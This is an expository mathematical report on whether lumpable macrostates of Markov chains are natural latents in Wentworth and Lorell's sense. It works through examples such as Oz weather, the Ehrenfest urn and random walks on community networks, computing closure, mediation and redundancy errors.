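# Whether Lumpable Macrostates Are Natural Latents

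## Lumpable macrostates, natural latents and the question between them

A microstate is the detailed configuration of a system, down to the position of every molecule in a gas or the face of every coin in a row. A macrostate is a coarser description, such as the temperature of the gas, the number of heads, or whether that number is odd or even. Any function of the microstate counts as a macrostate, but most such functions are useless. Two bodies of theory, with different origins, try to pick out the useful ones.

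John Kemeny and Laurie Snell set out the theory of lumpability in their 1960 textbook *Finite Markov Chains*. A macrostate is lumpable when its present value predicts its future as well as the full microscopic state does. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when one agent can be sure of translating its concepts into another's. Their answer relies on natural latents, which are variables that an observer can determine from each part of a system separately and that account for all the statistical dependence between the parts.

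Temperature seems to have both properties, so the two theories may describe the same variables in different ways. No published theorem appears to establish whether lumpability implies naturalness, either exactly or approximately, and the answer depends heavily on how the two properties are defined.

### Blocks and the lumpability condition

A Markov chain is a system that moves at random among a set of states, with probabilities that depend only on the state it occupies now. Those probabilities, laid out in a table, form the transition matrix. Kemeny and Snell's standing example is the weather in the Land of Oz, which Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, reproduce:

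| Today | Sun tomorrow | Rain tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rain | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Each row sums to one, and Oz never has two consecutive sunny days. Let X_t be the weather on day t. If an observer records only "Nice" (sun) or "Bad" (rain or snow), that record is a macrostate, Z_t. It divides the three microstates into two blocks, where each block is the set of microstates that share a value of Z_t.

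The Kemeny–Snell condition for strong lumpability requires that, for any two blocks (or one block paired with itself), every microstate in the first has the same total probability of moving into the second. Each total is a sum over entries in one row of the matrix. In Oz, a rainy day leads to Nice with probability 1/4 and to Bad with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A snowy day leads to Nice with probability 1/4 and to Bad with probability 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. The 3/4 is divided differently between rain and snow after a rainy day than after a snowy one, but the condition restricts only the total. The Nice block has a single member, so it meets the condition automatically. The macrostate is therefore a Markov chain in its own right, in which Nice is always followed by Bad, and Bad is followed by Nice with probability 1/4.

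The same weather matrix is not lumpable if we group sun and rain as "no snow" and leave snow by itself. A sunny day is followed by snow with probability 1/2 and a rainy day with probability 1/4, so an observer who knows only that it did not snow today is missing information about whether it will snow tomorrow. Lumpability therefore depends on both the matrix and the grouping.

The past values of the macrostate can affect a forecast only by shifting the odds among the microstates in the present block. If all of those microstates have the same probabilities of reaching each block, shifting the odds does not change the forecast, so the condition is sufficient. It is also necessary. If two microstates in one block had different probabilities, the macrostate's transition probabilities would depend on which one the chain started in, and no single small matrix could describe them. When the condition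 holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps, including the lag of T steps used in later comparisons, because the same small matrix applies at each step.

Symmetry is a common source of lumpability. Swapping the labels "Rain" and "Snow" leaves the Oz matrix unchanged, and Atay and colleagues use similar symmetries to find lumpable groupings in models with many interacting agents. But a chain can be lumpable without any such symmetry. In *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, Chakraborty (2026) constructs a chain on states 1 to 4 with blocks A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4}. State 1 leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. State 2 leads to states 2 and 4 with probability 0.5 each. The two rows differ, but each puts 0.5 on block B, and the rows for states 3 and 4 likewise each put 0.5 on block A. Geiger (2022) notes in *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains*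 that for any fixed grouping, the lumpable matrices form a null set, so a matrix with continuously distributed random entries has probability zero of being one of them.

### Weak lumpability and closure error

Strong lumpability requires the macrostate to be a Markov chain, with the same transition probabilities, from every starting distribution, while weak lumpability requires it to be a Markov chain from at least one. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows how much weaker the second requirement is. The chain again has four states, with blocks A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4}. From states 1 and 3 it jumps to state 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from states 2 and 4 it jumps to state 3 or 4 with equal probability. It violates the Kemeny–Snell condition as strongly as possible, since state 1 always leads to A and state 2 never does.

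But if the chain starts with all four states equally likely, its sequence of blocks behaves exactly like tosses of a fair coin. Each jump into a block is equally likely to land on either of its two states. So however long an observer has been recording blocks, the two states of the current block remain equally likely, and so do the two possible next blocks. Independent tosses form a Markov chain, so this chain is weakly lumpable. If the chain instead starts in state 1 with certainty, the two blocks are not equally likely at the first step.

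Terminology varies. Geiger gives "ordinary lumpability" as another name for strong lumpability. *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (2024) uses "Dynkin's condition" for the row check, and treats strong lumping as one extreme of weak lumping and a property called exact lumping as the other. Below, "lumpable" on its own means strongly lumpable.

Information theory provides a common unit, the bit, for comparing lumpability with naturalness. The entropy of a variable X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty about its value. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a variable whose value is certain has zero. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from learning Y, and it is zero exactly when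 X and Y are independent. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | W) = H(X | W) − H(X | Y, W), is the same reduction when W is already known.

The closure error of a macrostate is

I(X_t; Z_{t+1} | Z_t) = H(Z_{t+1} | Z_t) − H(Z_{t+1} | X_t).

It is the number of bits that the microstate adds to a prediction of the next macrostate, for an observer who already knows the present macrostate. (Z_t drops out of the last term because X_t determines it.) Geiger and Wu (2016), in *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains*, state that a chain is lumpable if and only if the closure error is zero, which links this quantity to the row check. They also use the closure error, one of several measures of approximate lumpability, as a cost function in a search for nearly lumpable groupings.

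The following values, calculated for this report, show how large closure errors can be. In the long run Oz has sun on 1/5 of days, rain on 2/5 and snow on 2/5. The Nice/Bad macrostate has a closure error of zero. For the failed grouping, snow against no snow, the uncertainty about tomorrow is 0.951 bits given today's macrostate and 0.925 bits given today's actual weather. Its closure error is therefore about 0.026 bits, so it breaks the rule only slightly. The weakly lumpable chain of Rosas and colleagues has a closure error of 1 bit, the maximum for a two-valued macrostate, because the blocks alone don't help predict the next block, while the microstate determines it. Chakraborty's chain also produces a sequence of fair coin tosses in the long run, but its closure error is zero. No amount of data on the blocks could distinguish these two chains, which differ only in whether knowing the microstate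 helps predict the next block.

Zero closure error guarantees lumpability only when the distribution of X_t gives every microstate positive probability. An information measure is an average over the states that occur, so the row of a state with probability zero doesn't affect it. Suppose that today in Oz is certain not to be sunny. Then "no snow" can only mean rain, so the macrostate determines the microstate, and the closure error of the failed grouping drops to zero even though the matrix still violates the Kemeny–Snell condition. If all the probabilities are positive, the average can be zero only if every row in a block gives the same probabilities for the next macrostate. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012) uses a similar step to prove a more general result, conditioning on a single microstate so that the starting distribution no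 longer matters. If every state of a chain can eventually reach every other, the chain's stationary distribution (the one that a further step leaves unchanged) is positive everywhere. The calculations that follow use a stationary distribution unless they name another.

Work on emergence in complex systems calls a macrostate informationally closed when knowing the microstate would not improve predictions of the macrostate's future. Atay and colleagues define informational closure with the one-step formula above, and show that the closure error is also an upper limit on how much the macrostate's earlier history can improve a forecast. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) reserves the phrase "macroscopic variable" for macrostates that are informationally closed, but allows the observer to use the macrostate's past and present values. Rosas and colleagues consider a system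 that cycles through a, b, c, d and back to a, with blocks {a, b} and {c, d}. Two successive blocks are enough to identify the exact position in the cycle, so an observer with a record of past blocks can predict the next block as well as one who knows the microstate. An observer who knows only the present block faces a closure error of 1 bit, and the chain is not lumpable.

### Mediation, redundancy and natural latents

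Wentworth and Lorell's theory of natural latents starts from a joint probability distribution over two or more observed variables X_1, …, X_n, here called the parts, and does not require a transition matrix. It adds another variable Λ, the latent, which a model uses to explain how the parts are related. A natural latent has to meet two conditions.

Mediation means that the parts are independent of one another given the latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a die of unknown bias. The rolls are dependent, since a run of sixes makes another six more likely, but knowing the bias makes them independent. The mediation error is the dependence that remains given the latent. They measure it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, of the true joint distribution from one in which the parts are independent given the latent. For two parts, this equals the conditional mutual information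 I(X_1; X_2 | Λ). *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* recasts the theory in terms of mutual information, which is easier to compare with closure error.

Redundancy means that each part alone determines the latent. If the parts are small patches of a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant to the extent that any single patch shows it. The redundancy error is the largest of the entropies H(Λ | X_i), which is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing the least informative part. Both errors are zero for an exact natural latent and small for an approximate one.

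The two conditions are in tension. A constant is perfectly redundant, because any part determines it, but it explains no dependence, while the complete list of parts is a perfect mediator but can't be determined from any single part. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median result, in effect the majority side, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, so the median is very nearly redundant. But it is a poor mediator, because a majority of heads is compatible with any bias from about a half up to one. Even when the median is known, 900 heads in one batch would be strong evidence for roughly 900 in the other.

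A variable that satisfies both conditions may not exist. For two parts, Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when some feature of X_1 always equals some feature of X_2, and the parts are independent given the value of that feature. An exact natural latent is essentially unique when it exists, since any two over the same parts determine each other. This follows from the theorem that a variable that mediates between the parts determines any variable that each part reveals. The same theorem underlies their guarantee of translation between models.

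The die's bias fails the redundancy condition when each of 1,000 rolls is a separate part, because a single roll gives very little information about the bias. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* contrasts this strong condition with a weaker one used in earlier work on natural latents, which requires any set of all but one of the parts to give approximately the same information about the latent as the full set does. The die's bias satisfies this weak redundancy, since 999 rolls are about as good as 1,000. With only two parts, the weak and strong conditions are the same, because leaving one part out leaves a single part. Wentworth and Lorell also suggest changing the parts. If the first 500 rolls are one part and the last 500 are the other, each half gives roughly the same estimate of the bias, so the bias comes close to meeting the strong condition. Below, "redundancy" means the strong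 kind unless the text specifies the weak one.

Wentworth and Lorell's example from physics is a gas at thermal equilibrium in a closed container. The parts are chunks of the gas, each small compared with the container but large enough to hold many molecules, and not too close together. An accurate measurement of any one chunk gives the temperature of all of them, so temperature is redundant to a very good approximation. Chaotic molecular motion scrambles everything else that distant chunks might have in common, so their detailed states are approximately independent given the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuitive case and compute no errors for it. The example also requires the observer to be uncertain about the temperature beforehand. If a thermostat holds the gas at a known temperature, then temperature is a constant with zero entropy. It still passes both tests, but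 only because there is no longer any dependence between the chunks to explain.

### What the question leaves open

Lumpability is defined for transition probabilities and a grouping of microstates into blocks, whereas naturalness is defined for a joint distribution and a division of the system into parts. Neither a transition matrix nor a grouping of microstates specifies those parts. In a system of coins, for example, "an even number of heads" is a block, while "the first ten coins" is a part. We therefore have to choose the parts before we can determine whether a macrostate is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separated in time or space. Their mathematics doesn't require this, but these are the two obvious choices for a system that has many components and changes over time.

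**The whole system at two times.** The parts are the present microstate, X_t, and the microstate T steps later, X_{t+T}. The candidate latent is the present macrostate, Z_t. The mediation error is I(X_t; X_{t+T} | Z_t), the information the present microstate gives about the later one beyond what the macrostate gives. The present microstate determines Z_t exactly, so the only redundancy error is H(Z_t | X_{t+T}), the uncertainty about the present macrostate that remains when the later microstate is known. An explanatory essay, also titled *Natural Latents*, gives the gas as an example of this kind too. The gas's average energy is a natural latent between its states at different times, because chaos quickly wipes out all other information.

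**Groups of components at one time.** The parts are two or more sets of components of the same microstate, such as two chunks of gas or the two halves of a row of coins. The candidate latent is again Z_t. For groups G and H with states X_G and X_H, the mediation error is I(X_G; X_H | Z_t), and the redundancy error is the larger of H(Z_t | X_G) and H(Z_t | X_H). The transition matrix affects these errors only through the distribution it produces over microstates.

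The question is whether the mediation and redundancy errors must be zero when the closure error is zero, and small when it is small.

Whether a lumpable macrostate is a natural latent can depend on which of the two choices of parts is used, even for one macrostate of one system. In a toy example worked out here, two displays each show a colour and a digit. Every second, a fair coin picks red or green for both displays, and each display independently draws a new random digit. The colour is a lumpable macrostate because every microstate has the same chances of leading to red or to green. It is an exact natural latent between the left and right displays at one moment, because either display reveals it and the digits are independent. It is not a natural latent between the whole system now and the whole system a second later, because the later displays carry no information about the earlier colour,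 which makes the redundancy error one bit.

The result reverses if only the left display has a colour, fixed permanently by a coin toss, and both displays keep drawing fresh digits. The colour is still lumpable because it never changes. It is now an exact natural latent between the two times, because it can be read from the system at either time and nothing else carries over. Between the two displays, it fails to be a natural latent by one bit, because it cannot be read from the right-hand display.

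## Whether a lumpable macrostate links earlier and later microstates

Across time, the two parts are the present microstate, X_0, and the microstate T steps later, X_T. The candidate latent is the present macrostate, Z_0. Lumpability guarantees that Z_0 predicts the later macrostate, Z_T, as well as X_0 does. Mediation is a stronger condition because it requires Z_0 to predict the later microstate, X_T, as well as X_0 does. Redundancy requires that Z_0 can be inferred from X_T. Lumpability has no obvious bearing on this because it concerns predicting later states from earlier ones.

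The numerical results below were calculated for this report unless a source is cited. They use a stationary starting distribution and a lag of one step unless another lag is given.

### Where the mediation error comes from

Since X_T determines Z_T, an observer can learn X_T in two stages, first its block and then its position within the block. The chain rule for mutual information adds up what X_0 contributes at each stage:

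I(X_0; X_T | Z_0) = I(X_0; Z_T | Z_0) + I(X_0; X_T | Z_0, Z_T).

The left-hand side is the mediation error. The term I(X_0; Z_T | Z_0) is the closure error at lag T, which is zero at every lag if the macrostate is lumpable. We call the other term, I(X_0; X_T | Z_0, Z_T), the within-block memory. It is the information that the present microstate gives about the later one to an observer who already knows both macrostates. The mediation error of a lumpable macrostate therefore equals its within-block memory, which lumpability does not constrain.

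Rosas and colleagues compare self-contained macrostates to software. When a script sets c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the physical details of the transistors. But those details may last for years without affecting c. If so, they are within-block memory, and the script's variables do not mediate between the computer's earlier and later physical states.

The mediation error can also be written as a difference. Because X_0 determines Z_0,

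I(X_0; X_T | Z_0) = I(X_0; X_T) − I(Z_0; X_T),

which is the total dependence between the two times minus the share that the macrostate accounts for. In the Land of Oz, today's weather gives 0.122 bits of information about tomorrow's. The lumpable Nice/Bad macrostate accounts for 0.073 of those bits, which leaves a mediation error of 0.049 bits. The remainder comes from the fact that rain tends to follow rain and snow tends to follow snow. An error of 0.049 bits sounds negligible, but it is two-fifths of all the dependence there was to explain.

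Larger systems can have far more within-block memory. Chakraborty analyses the Ehrenfest urn model, in which N numbered balls lie in two urns and each step moves one randomly chosen ball to the other urn. The macrostate is the number of balls in urn A. It is lumpable because, when urn A holds k balls, the next step lowers the count with probability k/N, regardless of which balls they are. In the long run all 2^N arrangements are equally likely, so for 100 balls the arrangement has an entropy of 100 bits, while the count has only about 4.4 bits. Chakraborty observes that predicting later counts does not require the information that the count discards.

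Most of that information still survives the next move, because 99 of the 100 balls stay where they are. The arrangements before and after a move share 100 − log₂ 100 = 93.4 bits. The count accounts for only 3.4 of those bits, so its mediation error is about 90 bits, even though its closure error is exactly zero.

### Recovering the old macrostate from the new microstate

The redundancy error, H(Z_0 | X_T), can't exceed H(Z_0 | Z_T), the uncertainty about the earlier macrostate given the later one, because X_T determines Z_T. The two are equal when the macrostate is lumpable and the chain is stationary and reversible. A chain is reversible if, in its stationary distribution, moves from state i to state j are as frequent as moves from j to i.

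A reversible chain has the same transition matrix when time runs backwards, so a grouping that is lumpable forwards is also lumpable backwards. Every microstate in a given later block therefore gives the same probabilities for the earlier block. Once an observer knows Z_T, the remaining detail in X_T gives no more information about Z_0.

In a stationary chain Z_0 and Z_T also have equal entropy, which makes H(Z_0 | Z_T) equal to H(Z_T | Z_0). For a lumpable macrostate of a stationary reversible chain, then,

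redundancy error = H(Z_0 | X_T) = H(Z_0 | Z_T) = H(Z_T | Z_0).

The last quantity is the uncertainty that remains about the future macrostate once its present value is known. If the macrostate is lumpable, also knowing the present microstate doesn't reduce this uncertainty. But redundancy requires the uncertainty to be close to zero, and it can be large even when the macrostate is lumpable.

Oz and the urn are both reversible. Oz's Nice/Bad macrostate is lumpable, but an observer can learn very little from tomorrow's weather about whether today was Nice, so the redundancy error is 0.649 bits out of an entropy of 0.722. In the urn, an observer can tell after a move that the earlier count was one higher or one lower, but the two are almost equally likely, so the redundancy error is 0.993 bits.

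Without reversibility, the later microstate can provide more information about Z_0 than the later macrostate does. In Chakraborty's four-state chain, with blocks A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4}, successive blocks are independent and equally likely, so knowing the later block leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the earlier one. But only 10% of arrivals at state 1 come from block A, compared with 67% of arrivals at state 4, so knowing the later microstate reduces the uncertainty to 0.862 bits. The mediation error is 0.503 bits, so this lumpable macrostate fails both conditions.

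Someone who observes only the blocks cannot tell that this chain is irreversible. Chakraborty points out that a stationary macrostate with two values always looks reversible, because the flows between the two blocks must balance. Reversing time does not preserve strong lumpability in general. Chakraborty's chain fails the row check when run in reverse, even though *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* proves that a stationary sequence of macrostates that is Markov forwards is also Markov backwards.

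Reversibility is sufficient for the equality but not necessary. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) contrasts ordinary lumpability, which concerns each state's probabilities of moving into each block, with exact lumpability, which requires all states in a block to have the same sum of incoming transition probabilities from each block. If a grouping is exactly lumpable and every state can reach every other, the stationary distribution is uniform within each block. The probabilities for the earlier block are then the same for every microstate in a later block, so the later macrostate again gives as much information about Z_0 as the later microstate does.

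A different grouping of the states in Rosas and colleagues' weakly lumpable chain shows how far apart the two uncertainties can be. States 1 and 3 lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. Let the macrostate be whether the state is odd or even. Every state leads to an odd state with probability 1/2, so this macrostate is lumpable. Its successive values are independent coin tosses, so the later macrostate gives no information about the earlier one.

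The earlier macrostate, by contrast, can be inferred with certainty from the later microstate, since only odd states lead to 1 or 2 and only even states lead to 3 or 4. The two odd states have identical rows in the transition matrix, as do the two even states, so the mediation error is zero. Odd/even is therefore an exact natural latent between successive microstates, although its own next value is pure chance. The later microstate preserves the old value in a different feature, whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and this information is lost after one more step.

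### Two bits that flip independently

A small reversible chain separates the two kinds of error completely. Let the microstate consist of two bits, Z and W, each starting as a fair coin toss. At each step Z flips with probability a and W flips with probability b, independently of each other and of the past. The macrostate is Z. Z flips with probability a whatever the value of W, so Z is lumpable for every a and b.

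The entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p is h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The chain is reversible because flips from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0 are equally likely, so the redundancy error is H(Z_0 | Z_1) = h(a). Given Z_0, X_0 provides further information about X_1 only through W, so the mediation error is I(W_0; W_1) = 1 − h(b).

One error depends only on a and the other only on b, so all four combinations of pass and fail occur:

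| a (flip probability of Z) | b (flip probability of W) | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) | Conditions that Z meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.081 | 0 | Both, approximately |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Mediation only |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.919 | Redundancy only, approximately |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.919 | Neither |

The closure error is exactly zero in every row, so lumpability does not imply mediation or redundancy across time, even approximately. It also sets no fixed limit on the mediation error. If the slow bit W were replaced with 1,000 independent copies, Z would still be lumpable, and its mediation error at b = 0.01 would be 919 bits.

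The approximate natural latent for the chain with a = 0.5 and b = 0.01 is W, with a redundancy error of 0.081 bits and a mediation error of zero. W is lumpable too, and so is the macrostate that records whether the two bits match. All three groupings pass the row check, but only W carries information from one time to the next.

The two partial failures have different causes. When a = b = 0.5, nothing carries over from one step to the next, so Z mediates only because there is no dependence to explain. A constant would also mediate, with no redundancy error. When a = b = 0.01, both bits persist. Z is easy to recover but omits half of the persistent information, and the approximate natural latent is the whole microstate, whose redundancy error is 0.162 bits.

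### From mediation back to lumpability

The implication does hold in the opposite direction, at a lag of one step. The mediation error is the sum of the closure error and the within-block memory, and neither can be negative. Hence

I(X_t; Z_{t+1} | Z_t) ≤ I(X_t; X_{t+1} | Z_t).

If Z_t mediates exactly between X_t and X_{t+1}, the closure error is zero, and Z is lumpable provided that every microstate has positive probability. The inequality also applies to approximate mediation, so a macrostate with a mediation error of 0.01 bits has a closure error of at most 0.01 bits.

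This proof doesn't use redundancy, so it applies to any macrostate that mediates, whether or not it is a natural latent. It also covers every exact natural latent between successive microstates, because redundancy makes such a latent a function of X_t, and any function of the microstate is a macrostate.

The result also follows from comparing rows of the transition matrix. One-step mediation requires all microstates in a block to have identical rows. Lumpability requires only that their rows have equal totals over each block, which identical rows always do. Zhang and Wang (2018), in *Spectral State Compression of Markov Processes*, call a chain aggregatable when the rows within each block are identical, and note that this is a special case of lumpability.

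Researchers applied a method for finding aggregatable groupings to records of New York taxi trips, treating each trip as a step in a random walk around the city. In an exactly aggregatable grouping, passengers from any two pickup points in the same group would have the same chance of ending up on each street. A lumpable grouping would only require the same chance of ending up in each group.

Zhang and Wang's analysis also suggests a quick test using the rank of the transition matrix, which is its number of linearly independent rows. An aggregatable chain has at most one distinct row per block, so its rank can't exceed the number of blocks. A lumpable chain can have a higher rank, which Zhang and Wang attribute to local dynamics inside the blocks. The two-bit chain with a = 0.01 has rank 2 when b = 0.5, matching the two values of Z. When b = 0.01, its rank is 4, so no macrostate with two values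 can mediate exactly.

At a lag of T steps the same inequality gives a weaker result. If Z_0 mediates exactly between X_0 and X_T, then I(X_0; Z_T | Z_0) = 0, which makes Z lumpable for the chain that an observer sees by looking only once every T steps. It need not be lumpable for the original chain. Consider this three-state example:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
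| 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Grouping states 2 and 3 together and leaving state 1 by itself is not lumpable, because state 2 leads to state 1 with probability 1/2 and state 3 never does. The closure error is 0.208 bits. The two-step probabilities from state 1 are the average of the three rows of the transition matrix, with weights 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. The first two rows are the same, so the average is two-thirds of (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) plus one-third of (0, 2/3, 1/3), which is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). States 2 and 3 give the same result. After two steps the distribution no longer depends on the starting state, so every macrostate of this chain mediates exactly at lag 2, including the one that is not lumpable at lag 1.

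That macrostate is not a natural latent at lag 2, because the later microstate gives no information about it, so the redundancy error equals its full entropy, 0.918 bits. The example disproves only the claim that mediation at some longer lag implies lumpability at lag 1.

No reversible chain can behave this way. Suppose that two copies of a reversible chain start in different microstates of the same block. The chain's matrix has a full set of real eigenvectors, so the difference between the copies' probability distributions is a sum of eigenvectors, each multiplied by its eigenvalue at every step. If the difference is exactly zero after T steps, every eigenvector in the sum has eigenvalue zero, so the difference was already zero after the first step. Exact mediation at any lag in a reversible chain therefore implies exact mediation at lag 1, which implies lumpability. The argument fails for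 approximate mediation, because the contribution of an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.5 becomes negligible after enough steps but never reaches zero.

### What an exact natural latent requires

None of the approximate passes in the two-bit table could be made exact without changing some probability to zero or one. This is because Wentworth and Lorell require a shared feature for an exact natural latent. Across time, this requirement becomes an equation, f(X_0) = g(X_T), that holds with certainty. They call such an equation a deterministic constraint.

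We can look for a constraint of this kind by drawing the possible earlier microstates in one column and the possible later ones in another, with a line from an earlier state to a later one whenever the transition over the lag has positive probability. If a line joins x and y, then f(x) must equal g(y), since otherwise the equation would sometimes fail. All the states in a connected piece of the drawing must therefore share one value.

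*Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) calls the label of the connected piece the common part of the two variables. Either variable determines it, and its entropy is at most their mutual information, with equality exactly when the variables are independent given the common part. An exact natural latent must be the common part, up to a renaming of values, so one exists exactly when the entropy of the common part equals I(X_0; X_T).

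If every transition over the lag has positive probability, the drawing has a line from every earlier state to every later one. Because the drawing is then a single connected piece, only a constant can be recovered both from X_0 alone and from X_T alone. A constant mediates between X_0 and X_T only if they are independent. In the two-bit chain, all one-step transitions are possible when a and b are strictly between 0 and 1, so Z cannot be an exact natural latent. Z is one if b = 0.5 and either a = 0, so that Z never changes, or a = 1, so that Z always flips. When Z always flips, an observer can recover Z_0 by reversing Z_1.

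Forbidden transitions don't guarantee an exact natural latent at lag 1. Oz never has two sunny days in a row, and Chakraborty's chain has several transitions of probability zero, but neither chain has such a latent because each drawing is still connected. The drawing for Rosas and colleagues' chain has two pieces, one for the odd starting states and one for the even ones.

Every move in the urn model changes the number of balls in urn A by one, so the count alternates between odd and even. The drawing therefore has two pieces, and the common part is whether the earlier count was odd or even. This macrostate is lumpable and perfectly redundant across time. For 100 balls, however, it accounts for only 1 of the 93.4 bits that the earlier and later arrangements share, so the urn model has no exact natural latent at lag 1.

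Péter Gács and János Körner proved in 1973 that a gap of this kind remains even when observers pool many independent copies of the two variables and tolerate a small error rate. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) derives the result from three quantities: the mediation error of a third variable, and the information that each of the original two variables gives about the third beyond what the other gives. All three quantities can be zero only if the original two variables are independent within every connected piece. The set of attainable triples is also closed, so if no third variable makes all three quantities zero, none can bring them all arbitrarily close to zero.

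The redundancy errors are at least as large as the two quantities that Csirmaz pairs with the mediation error. So if a joint distribution has no exact natural latent, the total error of its approximate ones has a positive minimum. That minimum can be small. In the two-bit chain with a = 0.01 and b = 0.5, it is at most 0.081 bits, which is the total error of Z.

At long lags, many chains have only approximate natural latents. If a finite chain can get from every state to every other and has no fixed period, all its transition probabilities are positive once the lag is long enough. At those lags, only a constant macrostate can satisfy a deterministic constraint between the two times.

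## Slow macrostates and information that survives over distance

The two-bit chain showed that a lumpable macrostate can pass or fail mediation and redundancy across time in any combination. How fast the macrostate changes and how fast the details inside each block change determine the outcome. Redundancy requires the macrostate to change slowly enough that an observer can recover its old value from the later microstate. Mediation requires those details to change so fast that the later microstate contains no information about their old values.

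Wentworth and Lorell call this combination timescale separation and list it among their intuitive examples of natural latents. They suppose that, over some number of steps T, one component of a Markov chain's state almost certainly stays the same and the other becomes almost independent of its starting value. The initial and final states then give the same estimate of the conserved component and are nearly independent conditional on it, so it should be an approximate natural latent between them.

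The choice of T matters because a longer lag can raise one error and lower the other. The state at step T + 1 depends on the past only through the state at step T, so another step can't add information about the starting state. As T increases, the redundancy error H(Z_0 | X_T) therefore never falls, and the mediation error I(X_0; X_T | Z_0) never rises. This holds for every macrostate of every Markov chain. The lags at which both errors stay below a chosen tolerance are therefore consecutive, though there may be none.

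Figures without a named source are again calculations for this report.

### A window of lags

In the two-bit chain, Z flips with probability a at each step and W flips independently with probability b. Let a = 0.0001 and b = 0.1, so that Z typically lasts for thousands of steps and W for about ten. A bit that flips with probability p at each step differs from its starting value after T steps with probability

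p_T = (1 − (1 − 2p)^T) / 2.

The redundancy error of Z at lag T is h(a_T), and its mediation error is 1 − h(b_T).

| Lag | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.0015 |
| 5 | 0.079 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.021 |
| 100 | below 0.0001 | 0.080 |
| 1,000 | below 0.0001 | 0.439 |
| 10,000 | below 0.0001 | 0.987 |

Z is lumpable at every lag in the table, but it is a good natural latent only in the middle rows. At lag 1, W has usually not flipped yet, so it links the two microstates in a way that Z doesn't account for. By lag 10,000, Z is nearly random again. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits for each error, Z is a natural latent from lag 5 to lag 131.

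Lowering a extends the window to longer lags, and moving b closer to 0.5 makes it start earlier. If the two bits flip at the same rate, the errors add up to exactly 1 bit at every lag, so they are never both small.

A larger system has more detail to lose, but this delays the start of the window less than one might expect. With 1,000 independent copies of W, the mediation error falls from 531 bits at lag 1 to 0.096 bits by lag 20 and 0.001 bits by lag 30, because the memory of each copy decays exponentially. This helps explain how temperature could be a natural latent for a gas with an enormous number of molecules, provided that memory of their detailed motions decays quickly enough.

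### Random walks on a network of communities

Rosas and colleagues study a walker on a network whose nodes belong to communities. All links within communities have the same strength, and all links between communities share a different strength. At each step the walker stays put with probability 1 − q. Otherwise it follows a link from its node, chosen with probability proportional to the link's strength. The macrostate is the walker's current community.

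The label is lumpable because all the nodes in a community have the same number of links of each strength. The walker's chance of moving to a given community is therefore the same from every node in its current community. This holds for any two link strengths, even if the links between communities are stronger.

To see when the label is also a natural latent, consider two communities of 50 nodes each, with q = 1/2. The label has 1 bit of entropy.

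| Strength of links within communities, relative to links between them | Mediation error, lag 1 (bits) | Redundancy error, lag 1 (bits) | Mediation error, lag 10 (bits) | Redundancy error, lag 10 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.14 | 0.815 | below 0.001 | 1.000 |
| 10 times | 1.88 | 0.270 | below 0.001 | 0.894 |
| 1,000 times | 1.84 | 0.006 | below 0.001 | 0.046 |

The mediation error at lag 1 is large in every row because the walker stays put half the time, so its present node strongly predicts its next one. After ten steps, the walker's position no longer indicates which node it started from. It still indicates the starting community only when the internal links are strongest, which makes the community label a natural latent at that lag. Even with those links, the redundancy error grows to 0.90 bits by lag 1,000.

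Rosas and colleagues assume that links within communities are much stronger than links between them. This doesn't guarantee that the community label changes slowly, because many weak external links can add up to a high total chance of leaving. In a network of 2,001 communities of 50 nodes each, a walker would leave its community on about two-thirds of its moves even if each internal link were 1,000 times as strong as each external one.

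Strong internal links are unnecessary at the opposite extreme, where two communities have no internal links and the walker moves at every step. The walker then alternates between the communities and lands on a random node each time. The label changes at every step, but it is an exact natural latent at every lag, because anyone who knows the lag can work out the old label from the new one. Redundancy therefore requires the macrostate to evolve predictably, which it most often does by staying the same.

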